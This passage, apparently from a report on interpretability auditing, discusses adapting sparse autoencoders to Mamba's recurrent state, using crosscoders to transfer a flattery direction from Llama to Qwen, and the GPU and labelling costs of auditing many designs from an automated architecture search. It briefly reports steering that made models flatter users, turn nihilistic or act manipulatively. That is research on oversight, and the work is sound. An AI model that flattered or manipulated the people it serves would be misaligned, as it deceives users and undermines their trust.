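| Matching individual neurons | Found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba |
| Reading attention patterns | Has no direct equivalent in layers without ordinary attention |

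Some parts of a model need new methods. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the values passed between layers, which don't show directly what Mamba keeps in memory. *WriteSAE* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders for the recurrent state. Barez and colleagues list extending interpretability methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

A crosscoder can save some of this work by translating known directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for flattery in Llama, which they had found without the crosscoder, and rebuilt it for Qwen from the ten most similar shared features. Steering with it made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. A direction for evil behaviour also carried over, but it made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. (The method is less suited to checking whether a parent's audit holds for a compressed child, since it struggled in preliminary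 tests when one model was a further-trained version of the other.)

Collecting the activations for one pair took three GPUs about a day, and training each crosscoder took one GPU another day, for a total of about 96 GPU-hours. Labelling and checking the features took about 500,000 queries to a commercial language model, nearly four for each feature in the dictionary. These figures leave out preliminary runs and the researchers' time. Because the findings vary with the seed, an auditor should train several crosscoders, and each one needs its own labels.

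An auditor could probably do this for one major model, but a search can produce designs much faster than anyone can examine them. At the same rate, comparing each of ASI-Arch's hundred or so successful designs with a known model would take about 10,000 GPU-hours in total, as much as the first stage of the search that produced them, and more than 50 million queries. Those designs are much smaller than the models in these experiments, so the comparisons would take less computing time, but the amount of labelling depends on the number of features and would fall only if the dictionary were smaller.

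An auditor could reduce the work by examining only the designs a developer intends to release. A search with a fixed list of components would also help, because the auditor could adapt the tools to each component once and then only retrain them for each design.
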